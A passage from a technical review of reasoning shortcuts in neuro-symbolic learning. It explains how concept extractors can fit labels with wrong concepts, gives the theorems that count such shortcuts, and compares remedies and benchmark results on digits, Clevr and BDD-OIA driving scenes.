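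In the driving task, the network can learn shortcuts even if the training images include all four combinations of red light and pedestrian, leaving green lights aside. Only the combination with neither leads to "go", so the network has to recognize it correctly. The other three all lead to "stop", so the network can mistake any of them for any other. That makes 1 × 3³ = 27 maps that preserve every label, of which 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps pedestrians and red lights. Another reports only a red light whenever either is present. If the extractor also has a concept for green lights, which the rule does not mention, the number of label-preserving maps rises to 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624.

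The third example labels two bits by their XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Two combinations lead to each label, so 2² × 2² = 16 maps preserve the labels, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If one shared network reads each bit separately, it has only four options: read both values correctly, flip them, read everything as 0, or read everything as 1. The last two fail because they make the bits match every time. Flipping is the one remaining shortcut. It gets every bit wrong but preserves the label, because two bits that differ still differ after both are flipped, and two that match still match.

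If the label is the sum of the two bits instead of their XOR, flipping both bits can change the label, since 0 + 0 would become 1 + 1. Whether the labels determine the concepts can therefore depend on the rule, even with the same network and images.

### Harmless until the rule changes

A car that swaps pedestrians and red lights stops exactly when it should. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing its concept extractor in an autonomous ambulance, whose rules allow it to cross a red light in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is in the street. During an emergency, the swapped concepts lead to these decisions:

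| In the street | Extractor's output | Car under the old rule | Ambulance under the new rule | Correct decision for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | **Go** | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The ambulance waits at an empty crossing and drives toward a person standing in the road. Both decisions follow logically from the new rules and the concepts predicted by the network, which has not changed since it passed its tests in a car.

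The harm a shortcut does depends on which one the network has learned. Of the 27 maps that fit the original driving rule, 15 would send the ambulance toward a pedestrian in at least one situation, and 8 would err only by stopping it when it could have gone. The remaining 4, one of which is the correct map, always give the right decision. One of the harmless shortcuts reports both a pedestrian and a red light whenever a pedestrian is present, which doesn't change the decision under either rule.

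Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe a similar failure in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*. A car that must stop for a red light or a vehicle ahead confuses the two but still stops when it should. When the task changes to deciding whether it may turn right, the same confusion makes it report a vehicle that isn't there and stop in traffic.

Further training may not repair the concepts either. In another example from Marconato and colleagues, developers take the network that confuses pedestrians with red lights and train it on a new task that includes stop signs. Because a stop sign also means "stop", the network may merge it with the already wrong red-light concept.

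### What labels can and cannot determine

*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) established the basic negative result, which Marconato and colleagues have since restated in more general terms. Write $f(x)$ for the concepts that a network extracts from an image $x$, and $f^*(x)$ for the true ones. Training on labels reaches its best possible score exactly when

$$\beta_K(f(x)) = \beta_K(f^*(x)) \quad \text{for almost every } x.$$

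The condition constrains the concepts only through the labels they lead to. Suppose two combinations, $c$ and $c'$, lead to the same label. An extractor that outputs $c'$ wherever it should output $c$, but is otherwise perfect, leads to the same labels as a perfect extractor and gets the same training score. The correct extractor is therefore only one of several that score equally well in training. Statisticians call it *non-identifiable*, meaning that even infinite data would not determine it.

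The theorem assumes that the labels depend on the image only through the concepts and the rules, that the rules are correct, and that the learner has unlimited data. These assumptions favor the learner, so the failure cannot be due to bad labels or too few examples. But the theorem also assumes that the network can represent any function from images to concepts, including one that treats a 5 differently depending on the digit beside it. Real networks are more limited, and training steers them toward some functions rather than others. The theorem therefore proves that labels alone do not determine the concepts, but it does not predict which concepts a given network will learn.

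Switching to another neuro-symbolic method does not avoid the problem. The methods treat uncertain concepts differently, but they all derive the same label from the same concepts when the extractor is certain of them. A shortcut is *deterministic* if it maps each true combination of concepts to a single learned combination with certainty, and a deterministic shortcut for one method is a shortcut for all of them. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* makes this point for DeepProbLog, for methods that soften the rules with fuzzy logic, and for the semantic loss.

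Yang and colleagues argue that abductive learning, which trains the extractor on the concepts that best explain each label, is less prone to reasoning shortcuts. They measure the risk as the loss on the true concepts minus the training loss, and prove that this difference is smaller for abductive learning. But abductive learning computes its training loss from the probability of one explanation, while a probabilistic layer uses the total probability of all of them. For the same extractor, abductive learning's training loss is therefore at least as high, so the difference can be smaller even if the concepts are no better. Their further result, that a well-chosen distance between explanations limits the risk, is more informative about the concepts themselves.

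### Counting the shortcuts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) turned the negative result into a count. The number of deterministic shortcuts in a task is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta_K(\alpha(c^*)) = \beta_K(c^*) \text{ for every } c^* \text{ in the training data}\big\} \; - \; 1,$$

where the sum covers every deterministic map that the network is capable of producing. It counts the maps that preserve all the training labels and subtracts one for the correct map. Besides correct rules, the theorem assumes that each image determines its concepts unambiguously and that each combination of concepts determines a single label. The red shape in the fog, which could be a traffic light or a person in a red coat, violates the assumption about images.

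If the training data includes every combination and the network can produce any map, the sum has a simple form. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, showed that the number of maps is

$$\prod_{y} |S_y|^{|S_y|},$$

where $S_y$ is the set of combinations that lead to the label $y$. Each combination in $S_y$ can go to any member of $S_y$, so a label with $n$ combinations contributes a factor of $n^n$. This is where the 1 × 3³ for driving and the 2² × 2² for XOR come from. The factor is 1 only if a single combination leads to the label, so the product is 1, and the task free of shortcuts, only if this is true of every label.

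The product grows very fast. For the sums of two digits from 0 to 9, it gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps if the network takes in both images at once, but only the correct map if the network reads each image separately. This is because a network that reads each image separately gives identical digits the same reading, so it can get 14 from two 7s only by reading each as a 7. The design of the network can therefore matter far more than the amount of data.

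Combinations missing from the training data increase the number of concept maps that fit it. Suppose the driving data contains pedestrians and red lights but never both together. The network can then read a red light alone in three ways, a pedestrian alone in three ways and the unseen combination in four, which makes 36 maps instead of 27. Nine of them read a pedestrian at a red light as an empty road, so the car drives on. All nine are shortcuts by the formal definition, even the one that recognizes every concept correctly on the kinds of scenes in the training data. This misreading comes from a failure to generalize to new combinations, and more varied data can prevent it, but such data can't prevent the other 26 shortcuts.

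### When a count of zero is enough

The count covers only deterministic maps, but a network can also split probability between interpretations of the same input. Shown a red light alone, it might assign 0.5 to "red light only" and 0.5 to "red light and pedestrian". Both lead to "stop", so the network still predicts the label with certainty and gets a perfect training score.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, proved when hedging can be ignored. If a task has no deterministic shortcuts, then every predictor that reaches the best possible score on the labels has learned the correct concepts. Their theorem, which also covers systems that learn their rules from data, keeps the assumptions behind the count and adds one about the inference layer, which they call *extremality*. When each combination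 of concepts determines its label, extremality amounts to

$$\max_y \; p\big(y \mid \lambda\, c + (1-\lambda)\, c'\big) < 1$$

for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and any two combinations $c$ and $c'$ that lead to different labels. Here $\lambda c + (1-\lambda)c'$ stands for an extractor that assigns probability $\lambda$ to $c$ and the rest to $c'$.

The condition requires that hedging between concept combinations with different labels leave the label uncertain. Suppose an extractor gives equal probability to "0 and 1" and "0 and 2". A probabilistic layer then gives the sums 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each, so hedging lowers the training score whichever sum is correct. An inference layer that violates the condition might instead predict 1 with confidence. The network could then encode the label in its uncertainty and reach a perfect score without ever settling on a digit. Probabilistic layers,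 the semantic loss, and Logic Tensor Networks with the usual fuzzy operators all satisfy the condition.

The theorem applies to networks that reach the optimum with unlimited data. It gives developers a clear target of reducing the count to zero by changing the rules, the data or the network. It does not measure how wrong the concepts are when training stops short of the optimum.

### How far the concepts can drift

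Yang and colleagues studied the worst case. They measure how much the rules reveal about the concepts by counting the combinations that a label excludes, averaged over the labels in the data:

$$D_K = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\text{number of combinations } c \text{ that contradict } y \text{ under } K\big].$$

With $C$ combinations, $D_K$ is at most $C - 1$, and it reaches that maximum when every label leaves exactly one combination possible. For red lights and pedestrians, $C$ is 4. The label "go" excludes three combinations and "stop" excludes one. If each label applies to half the images, $D_K$ is 2, one short of the maximum.

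Their theorem states that if $D_K$ is below $C - 1$ and the network can represent any function, some extractor has zero loss on the labels and infinite loss on the concepts. The concept loss on an image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the true concepts. It is 4.6 if that probability is one in a hundred, 13.8 if it is one in a million, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. An infinite loss therefore means that the network is completely confident and wrong on some of the images, possibly a small share. In the driving task, a network with zero label loss still reads every empty road correctly, so all of its concept loss comes from images labeled "stop".

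Like the non-identifiability theorem, this result proves that bad extractors exist, but not how likely training is to find one. It also shows that the concept loss can remain high no matter how low the label loss falls, unless something else restricts the network.

### A guarantee for networks that read one item at a time

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, found a restriction that is sufficient for some tasks. The input must consist of $k$ separate items, such as digit images, and one shared network must read each of them by itself. The rule must also pass a test, which Marconato and colleagues call *$k$-unambiguity*:

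$$\beta_K(c, c, \dots, c) \neq \beta_K(c', c', \dots, c') \quad \text{whenever } c \neq c'.$$

If all the items are the same, the label must reveal what they are. Addition meets this condition because two 3s and two 5s have different sums, and multiplication meets it too. XOR does not, because two 0s and two 1s both give 0.

When a rule passes, a low label error forces the concept error down:

$$\text{concept error} \leq O\big((\text{label error})^{1/k}\big) \quad \text{as the label error approaches } 0.$$

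To see why, suppose that 10% of the images are 3s that the network classifies as 5s. If the images in each pair are drawn independently, both are misclassified 3s in 1% of pairs, and the network outputs 10 instead of 6. This confusion therefore causes a label error of at least 1%, so a label error below 1% rules out any single confusion that affects 10% or more of the images.

Addition does better than this because misreading just one digit always changes the sum. The concept error then shrinks in proportion to the label error rather than to its square root. Multiplication lacks this advantage because misreading a digit doesn't change the product when another digit is 0.

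The difference also affects how much data is needed. Wang and colleagues proved that the number of examples sufficient for a concept error of $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^k$ in general, but only as $1/\epsilon$ for rules like addition. With two images and a target of 1%, these factors are 10,000 and 100, before multiplying by constants that depend on the task. Their proof assumes that the items are independent draws from one distribution, that some network of the chosen design fits all the labels, and that the design has limited capacity. (The technical measure of capacity is the Natarajan dimension, which must be finite.)

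The digits in the digit reader's two training sums were not independent. Addition passes the test, but in that data a 4 always came with a 5, and no digit was paired with itself. Wang and colleagues show that if a rule fails the test, a network can make no label errors and still be wrong about every concept, as happened with the flipped bits in the XOR task.

He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, object that the test often makes no sense in practice, because identical items may not be a valid input. A Sudoku row, for example, can't consist of nine 3s. They propose treating each group of images that share a true concept as an unknown in a puzzle, with every training example as a clue. The task is learnable if the puzzle has exactly one solution. For the digit reader, the clues are "the reading of 4 plus the reading of 5 is 9" and "the reading of 3 plus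 the reading of 2 is 5", and many solutions satisfy both.

He and Li prove that, if there are several solutions, the expected concept error with unlimited data is at most $d/L$, where $L$ is the number of concepts and $d$ is the number on which the solutions disagree. For example, if a model that classifies the ten digits could confuse only the 2 and the 3, the bound would be 2/10. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* takes a similar approach, which lets software look for shortcuts before training begins.

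Their result makes the strong assumption that the network already groups the images correctly, with all 3s in one group and no other digits among them. The network then only has to learn which digit each group represents. This assumption is plausible for neat handwritten digits but less so for street scenes. The guarantee of Wang and colleagues doesn't fit street scenes either, because it requires a shared network to process each object as a separate input, and a pedestrian and a traffic light appear in the same photograph.

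### Shortcuts in ordinary training

The theorems don't establish whether networks that could learn the right concepts actually learn wrong ones. Marconato, Teso and Passerini tested this on a task with no perceptual difficulty. They gave DeepProbLog three bits as numbers rather than images and trained it to predict whether the number of 1s is odd. Four combinations lead to each label, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps from input bits to predicted bits fit the labels. The model fitted the labels but learned a shortcut. It only had to copy its input to get the concepts right, but it did not, because the other maps fit the labels equally well. The example shows that shortcuts occur even in a trivial task, but not how often they occur.

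Bortolotti and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on harder inputs, with the correct rules supplied. In one task, the label is the sum of two handwritten digits, and in another it is only whether that sum is odd or even. A third task uses Clevr, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, and a logical formula sorts scenes of two to four simple objects into three classes. In all three tasks, the network processed each digit or object separately. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* reports results for BDD-OIA, the dataset of real driving scenes. In the full version of BDD-OIA, the system predicts four possible actions from 21 concepts. The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

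| Task | Do shortcuts exist? | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | No | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Whether the sum is odd or even | Yes | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Clevr scenes | Yes | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| BDD-OIA driving scenes | Yes | 0.71 | 0.39 |

The two digit tasks make the most informative comparison because they use the same kind of images and the same concepts. The network can evidently learn to recognize the digits, since it does so almost perfectly when the label is their sum. When the label is only whether the sum is odd or even, label accuracy stays just as high, but the concept score falls by more than half, which an inability to recognize digits cannot explain.

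Bortolotti and colleagues also measured how far the network merged different concepts into one. The score, where 0 means no merging, was 0.01 for the sum task, 0.36 for the odd-or-even task, and 0.57 for Clevr. This suggests that training favors simple shortcuts. For example, to tell whether a sum is odd, a network can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, which takes two categories instead of ten.

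The sum of two digits is safe from reasoning shortcuts only when the network reads the images separately. This probably explains why Song and Hoehndorf's system added digits accurately but recognized them poorly. The system could swap the left and right digits, which suggests that its extractor had access to both images. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and they match the prediction from the count.

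The evidence from BDD-OIA is closer to real use but harder to interpret. The concept score of 0.39 means that the system often misidentified what was in the scene, much as in Song and Hoehndorf's driving task. But the label score of 0.71 is far from perfect, so the network had not reached the optimum that the theorems describe. Some of the concept errors probably come from objects that are small, rare or hard to see, and would remain even without a shortcut. None of the driving experiments here has a control as clean as the pair of digit tasks, in which only the label changes.

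It is also hard to gauge how common shortcuts are in real applications, as Marconato and colleagues conclude. They cite many cases in which ordinary training led to shortcuts, and conclude that shortcuts occur naturally in neuro-symbolic benchmarks. But these cases come only from benchmarks, some of which researchers built to study shortcuts.

### What shortcuts leave intact

Marconato and colleagues argue that shortcuts don't make neuro-symbolic predictors unusable. A shortcut by definition preserves the labels on the training data, so a predictor with wrong concepts can be just as accurate there as one with the right concepts. Someone who needs only accurate, rule-abiding labels under conditions like those in training loses nothing. For example, if a factory uses a camera to sort parts into "accept" and "reject", confusing a scratch with a dent may not matter as long as both lead to "reject"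 and the rule stays the same.

Outputs also remain valid, even on new kinds of input, because validity does not depend on whether the concepts are grounded correctly. Label accuracy is less robust, because a shortcut preserves it only for the rules and concept combinations seen in training.

Some tasks have no shortcuts. In addition with separate reading, for example, both theory and experiments show that training on labels alone recovers the digits. Even where shortcuts exist, a network may learn the intended concepts. The driving rule has 26 shortcuts, but the chance of learning the right map is not necessarily 1 in 27. A network that already distinguishes people from lamps, perhaps from earlier training on other images, might learn the correct map more easily than most of the others.

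This reply refutes the claim that shortcuts ruin every neuro-symbolic system. It gives less support to the argument for reliability, because a developer can't determine from label accuracy whether the concepts are grounded correctly. The factory's sorter works, but if the factory later decides to repair dented parts and scrap scratched ones, it can't assume that the old concepts will distinguish them.

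Safe tasks are also likely to be rare among complicated ones. The 21 yes-or-no concepts in BDD-OIA have 2,097,152 combinations, while its four yes-or-no actions have only 16. If every combination of concepts were possible, at least one set of actions would correspond to 131,072 or more of them. Many combinations cannot occur in traffic, but far more than 16 remain. For a task like this, correct rules and labels alone cannot determine the concepts. Either the network's design has to exclude the wrong maps, or developers have to supply information that the labels do not contain.

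## Detecting and reducing reasoning shortcuts

A shortcut still produces the correct labels, so developers can't detect it from label accuracy. Even a large separate test set doesn't help if it contains the same combinations of concepts as the training data. To find shortcuts, developers have to analyze the rules, label the true concepts in some examples, or compare several networks.

### Counting shortcuts before training

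Developers can estimate the number of shortcuts before training because it depends on the rules, the combinations of concepts in the data and the design of the network. Estimating it is difficult because the number of candidate maps from true to learned concepts grows quickly. Two yes-or-no concepts have 256 maps, three have about 16.8 million, and four have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

Marconato and colleagues describe a tool called countrss that estimates the number of reasoning shortcuts without listing them. It represents each map from true values to learned values as a grid of zeros and ones, in which a 1 means that the network reads a particular true value as a particular learned value. It then writes a logical formula whose solutions are the maps that preserve every label, and an approximate solver estimates the number of solutions. This estimate is close to the true count with high probability.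 But countrss assumes that the network processes separate objects separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large. It can therefore miss shortcuts available to a network that processes a whole street scene at once.

Developers may only need to know whether a task has any shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* gives a procedure in which a logic solver searches for a reading of the concepts, other than the intended one, that satisfies all the constraints. If the solver finds none, the procedure certifies that the task has no shortcuts.

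A quicker test would be to swap two concepts and check whether any constraint breaks. If none does, the swap is a shortcut. But a task can still have shortcuts even if every such swap breaks a constraint. Suppose the concepts are 0, 1 and 2, arranged in a circle so that 0 follows 2, and the constraints require only that the second symbol follows the first and the third follows the second. Swapping any two concepts breaks a constraint, but reading 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and 2 as 0 satisfies both.

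The paper proves that certification is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every rule set. In practice, the solver needed less than 0.6 seconds on each of eight benchmark tasks, with the search capped at 10,000 alternatives. Five of the results were:

| Task | Shortcuts if the network may merge concepts | Shortcuts if it may not |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of digits from 0 to 4 | 2 | 0 |
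| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 35 | 1 |
| Clevr scenes | At least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA driving scenes | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 |

The second row shows how a certificate can mislead. The training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets all four sums right, even though it merges 2 and 4. The procedure normally considers only one-to-one readings, so it would miss this one and certify the task as safe. Such a certificate is reliable only if something else prevents the network from merging concepts.

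The procedure can remove the shortcuts it finds by fixing the meaning the network assigns to particular concepts, which amounts to asking a person for annotations. One or two fixes were enough for the digit tasks. BDD-OIA needed 21 fixes for its 21 concepts, so the rules did not ground any of them. However, the analysis represented BDD-OIA by only a handful of synthetic examples. The full dataset would rule out more interpretations and might need fewer fixes.

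### Checking a trained network

If developers have true concepts for even a modest test set, they can compare them with the network's output in a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the network reads each true concept as each possible concept. A related measure, *concept collapse*, summarizes how far the network merges concepts:

$$\text{collapse} = 1 - \frac{p}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of concept values in the table and $p$ is the number that the network ever predicts. A digit reader that outputs 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit has a collapse of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. But a network that flips every bit in the XOR task has a collapse of 0, because it still uses both values. The confusion matrix would show the error immediately.

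Without annotations, developers can train several networks to high label accuracy and see whether they agree on the concepts. One way is to average the concept probabilities of $r$ networks and compute the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of the result:

$$H\Big(\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} p_j(c \mid x)\Big).$$

Suppose two networks see an image of a red light. One is certain that it shows only a red light, and the other is certain that it shows only a pedestrian. Each reading gets an average probability of 0.5, so the entropy of the averaged prediction is 1 bit. If both were certain of the same reading, the entropy would be 0.

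If networks disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because training seems to favor simple shortcuts, and several networks may learn the same one.

### Processing objects separately

Designing the network to process each object separately can remove many shortcuts without any annotations. The extractor then cannot assign one object's concepts to another, so an adder can no longer swap the left and right digits.

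*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* tested for reasoning shortcuts on digit addition, with every pair of digits in the training data. It evaluated 30 networks for each of three methods, all of which fitted the labels almost perfectly. When the networks processed both images together, 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of those trained with the semantic loss and all of the Logic Tensor Networks learned a shortcut. None did when they processed the images separately.

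This remedy fails if the training data is too limited. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the training set contains only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones. Since an even pair such as 2 and 8 has the same sum as an odd pair such as 3 and 7, a network can swap even digits for odd ones and still get the training sums right. Networks trained with the semantic loss processed the images separately and reached a label F1 score of 0.99 but a concept F1 score of 0.002.

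Photographs also have to be divided into objects first, using either hand-drawn boxes, which most datasets lack, or an object detector, whose mistakes then enter the training data.

Other design changes restrict how the network connects to the rules. Takemura and Inoue (*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, 2026) encode rules and constraints together in a single matrix and find that such design choices strongly affect whether shortcuts appear. Their method grounds concepts one-to-one, which rules out merging. On MNIST-EvenOdd, such a restriction would leave only one of the 35 shortcuts in the table above, and that one mislabels digits without merging any.

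### Adding rules and tasks

Developers can also make the rules more informative. In the driving task, they might add that a traffic light is never red and green at once. A car that swaps pedestrians and red lights would then break this rule whenever a person crosses at a green light, because it would report both a red and a green light. This works only if the training data includes such scenes.

The new rule still leaves many shortcuts. If red and green lights never occur together, six combinations of the three driving concepts remain. For a network that reads whole scenes, 5,184 maps fit the labels without the rule and 1,024 fit with it. The network can still read a pedestrian at a green light as a pedestrian at a red light, for example, because the car must stop in both cases.

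Adding rules takes expert time but no annotation. It isn't always possible. For example, the rule for addition is already complete, so any real change to it would change the task. Few experiments have tested this remedy, but Song and Hoehndorf's ordering rule for digits is an encouraging case, as it roughly doubled their system's concept score.

Another option is to train the same extractor on several tasks at once. This has the same effect as joining the tasks' rules with "and", because the concepts must give the right label in every task. Whether this removes a shortcut depends on the tasks. For example, the digit reader that trains on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 could also be trained to predict whether the first digit is larger than the second. It would still get every label right if it read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1.

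Marconato and colleagues propose adding the product instead and mistakenly state that only the correct digits then fit both examples. The labels are now 9 and 20 for the first pair and 5 and 6 for the second, but swapping 4 with 5, 3 with 2, or both changes neither the sum nor the product of either pair. Four readings therefore fit, and three of them are shortcuts. A third example that pairs the 4 with the 3, labeled 7 and 12, would rule out all three.

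With better data, the idea works very well. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* includes an experiment with three pairs of digits:

| Training labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Product only | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Sum and product | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The numbers are concept F1 scores. Adding a second task requires a second set of labels for the same images, and a suitable task may be hard to find outside arithmetic. For driving, pedestrians and red lights would have to lead to different decisions in the second task, as they do for the ambulance.

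### Changing what training rewards

Several remedies add a term to the training loss and need no annotations. *Reconstruction* adds a second network, the decoder, which redraws the input from the concepts. If the extractor reads both 3s and 5s as 5, the decoder receives the same concept for both and cannot redraw both accurately, so the added term penalizes merging them.

Perfect reconstruction leaves only one-to-one maps. If $n$ combinations of concepts lead to the same label, that label contributes a factor of $n!$ to the count instead of $n^n$. Marconato and colleagues calculated that this cuts the number of maps for the parity of three bits from 65,536 to 576. For the driving rule with pedestrians and red lights, the number falls from 27 to 6.

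Reducing the number of maps doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. Reconstruction cuts the maps from 27 to 6, but the share that would send the ambulance toward a pedestrian rises from 56% (15 of 27) to 67% (4 of 6). This is because reconstruction removes harmless mergers along with harmful ones and keeps the swap of pedestrians and red lights.

Reconstruction also assumes that the decoder relies on the concepts to determine which digit to draw. The decoder usually also receives variables for style, such as handwriting, and if these reveal the digit, the extractor can merge concepts without increasing the reconstruction error. Reconstruction is even harder for street scenes, because the system has to separate a pedestrian from the background before redrawing them, which again requires boxes or outlines.

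*Contrastive learning* discourages the network from merging different concepts, and it doesn't need a decoder. It trains the network to assign the same concepts to two slightly altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images. This can separate 3s from 5s, but it doesn't establish which group is which, so the network can still swap them. The alterations also have to preserve meaning; for example, turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. No theorem guarantees that contrastive learning reduces the number of shortcuts, and Marconato and colleagues list no benchmark results for it.

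*Entropy maximization* rewards the network for using all the concepts about equally often over a batch of images. It requires very little computation and discourages the network from reading every even digit as 0. But it does not prevent the network from swapping one concept for another, and it encourages the network to predict rare concepts too often.

*Smoothing* prevents the extractor from becoming too confident in any combination of concepts. This excludes deterministic shortcuts, but a network can still spread probability across combinations that lead to the same label. Smoothing also limits confidence in the correct concepts, so it conflicts with reconstruction and with training on annotations.

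If a network has only relabeled its concepts, for example by outputting 8 for every 4, developers can correct the names afterward with a few annotated images. They cannot do this if the network has merged concepts, because renaming cannot separate 3s from 5s once the network treats them alike. Methods that only prevent merging can therefore still be useful as a first step, before developers correct the names.

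### Annotating concepts

Concept supervision supplies the missing information directly by penalizing the network when it gets annotated concepts wrong. For the driving rule, annotating scenes that contain only a pedestrian reduces the 27 maps to 9. Adding annotations for scenes that contain only a red light leaves 3, and adding them for scenes that contain both leaves only the correct map.

In the worst case, developers have to annotate every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can learn the annotated combinations correctly and still misread the rest. This is impractical for 21 yes-or-no concepts, which have about two million combinations. Developers need far fewer annotations if the network recognizes each concept in the same way whatever else is in the scene.

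*Prototypes* make a few annotations go further. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a network $f$ that turns each image into a point in space. The prototype $\mu_c$ of a concept is the average position of its annotated examples. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the more probable that concept is:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x) - \mu_c \rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert f(x) - \mu_{c'} \rVert^2)}.$$

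If the squared distances to the prototypes for 3 and 5 are 1 and 4, and the other prototypes are much farther away, the probability of a 3 is about 0.95. Training still uses the rules and labels, but every update also depends on how close the image is to the annotated examples. In an ordinary network, an image without annotated concepts affects training only through the rules and its label.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved that annotating one example of each concept can leave as few shortcuts as annotating the concepts in every image. The proof assumes that images of the same concept form a tight cluster, away from images of other concepts. This is reasonable for handwritten digits but more doubtful for pedestrians, who may be children, people in wheelchairs, or people partly hidden behind a van.

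They compared the remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, where separate processing had failed. All the networks in this table read the digits separately, and the scores are concept F1 scores:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| All 4s and 9s annotated | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
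| Entropy and annotated 4s and 9s | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes, one annotated image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Prototypes were the only remedy that worked reliably by itself. Combining an entropy term with annotations worked for two of the methods, probably because the annotations fix some digits and the entropy term forces the network to use the others. The combination did not work for the semantic loss, whose separate label network gives it more freedom to fit the labels without learning good concepts.

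Prototypes need an example of nearly every concept. On Kand-Logic, a task with colored geometric shapes, DeepProbLog with prototypes had a concept score of 0.94 when every concept had an example. The score fell to 0.65 when one concept had no example and to 0.42 when two had none.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) introduces Soft-PNet, which makes prototypes easier to apply because developers don't have to design a new logical loss for each task. Soft-PNet stores a list of concept combinations that satisfy the rules, weights them by how well they match the prototypes, and trains the network toward the weighted average. It read 96% of digits correctly on MNIST-EvenOdd, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searches for valid combinations without prototypes. On small Sudoku grids, the figures were 99% and 32%. All the tests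 used synthetic tasks, so they don't show whether real objects cluster well enough for the method to work.

### What has worked on driving scenes

The results on BDD-OIA, with its photographs of real traffic, are much weaker. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* tried two remedies with DeepProbLog:

| Training | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Labels and entropy | 0.72 | 0.48 |
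| Labels and concept annotations | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Labels, annotations and entropy | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Concept annotations only | 0.65 | 0.60 |

These figures also help explain why DeepProbLog's concept score is only 0.39 when it learns from labels alone. An extractor trained only on annotations reaches 0.60, so the images must contain enough information for at least that score. The difference between the two scores, roughly a third of the distance from 0.39 to a perfect score, is due to shortcuts or something else that annotations correct. Much of the rest probably comes from objects that are hard to see and from bad annotations. For left turns, the annotators marked concepts as absent in many scenes where they were needed to explain the label, and the network learned to do the same.

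Annotations lowered the label score slightly, so a developer who chose models by label accuracy would reject the one with better concepts. The entropy term improved concepts less, but it didn't reduce label accuracy and required no annotation.

Prototypes, so effective on digits, helped only a little here. Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 driving images with all 21 concepts, which is 2,646 yes-or-no judgments. Concept collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, but the concept F1 score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, and the variation between runs was larger than the whole gain. (Their starting score is far below the 0.39 in the table above, so the two experiments must have differed in training or scoring, and their results are not directly comparable.)

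Andolfi and Giunchiglia also tested what happens when the annotated images stay fixed and more driving images are added with labels only. Both models trained on the same annotations, but the concepts of the ordinary DeepProbLog model got worse as the data grew, while the prototype model stayed stable. The extra images strengthened the signal from the labels, which cannot distinguish good concepts from bad ones.

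Marconato and colleagues list results on BDD-OIA for four of ten remedies: concept supervision, prototypes, entropy maximization and abductive learning. They conclude that none of the four removes all the shortcuts. The six without results include joint tasks and separate processing. Removing every shortcut is a demanding standard, and concept supervision clearly helps, but a concept score of about 0.6 is too low for a safety argument that relies on the car identifying pedestrians correctly.

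### Concepts from pretrained models

Vision-language models, which train on huge numbers of images with text, could make annotation much cheaper. A developer can use such a model to label whether each image contains a pedestrian, then use the labels as concept supervision. This should help because captions describe people and traffic lights differently, so a model that matches images with captions, unlike one that only learns when to stop, has to tell them apart.

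The evidence so far is mixed. Marconato and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst and colleagues, in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. Newer models are considerably more capable, so those error rates are probably out of date, but the studies still show that developers should measure whether the concepts are right rather than assume it. Stein and colleagues also found that language models asked to invent both the concepts and the program for a task sometimes produce poorly grounded symbols that still give accurate answers.

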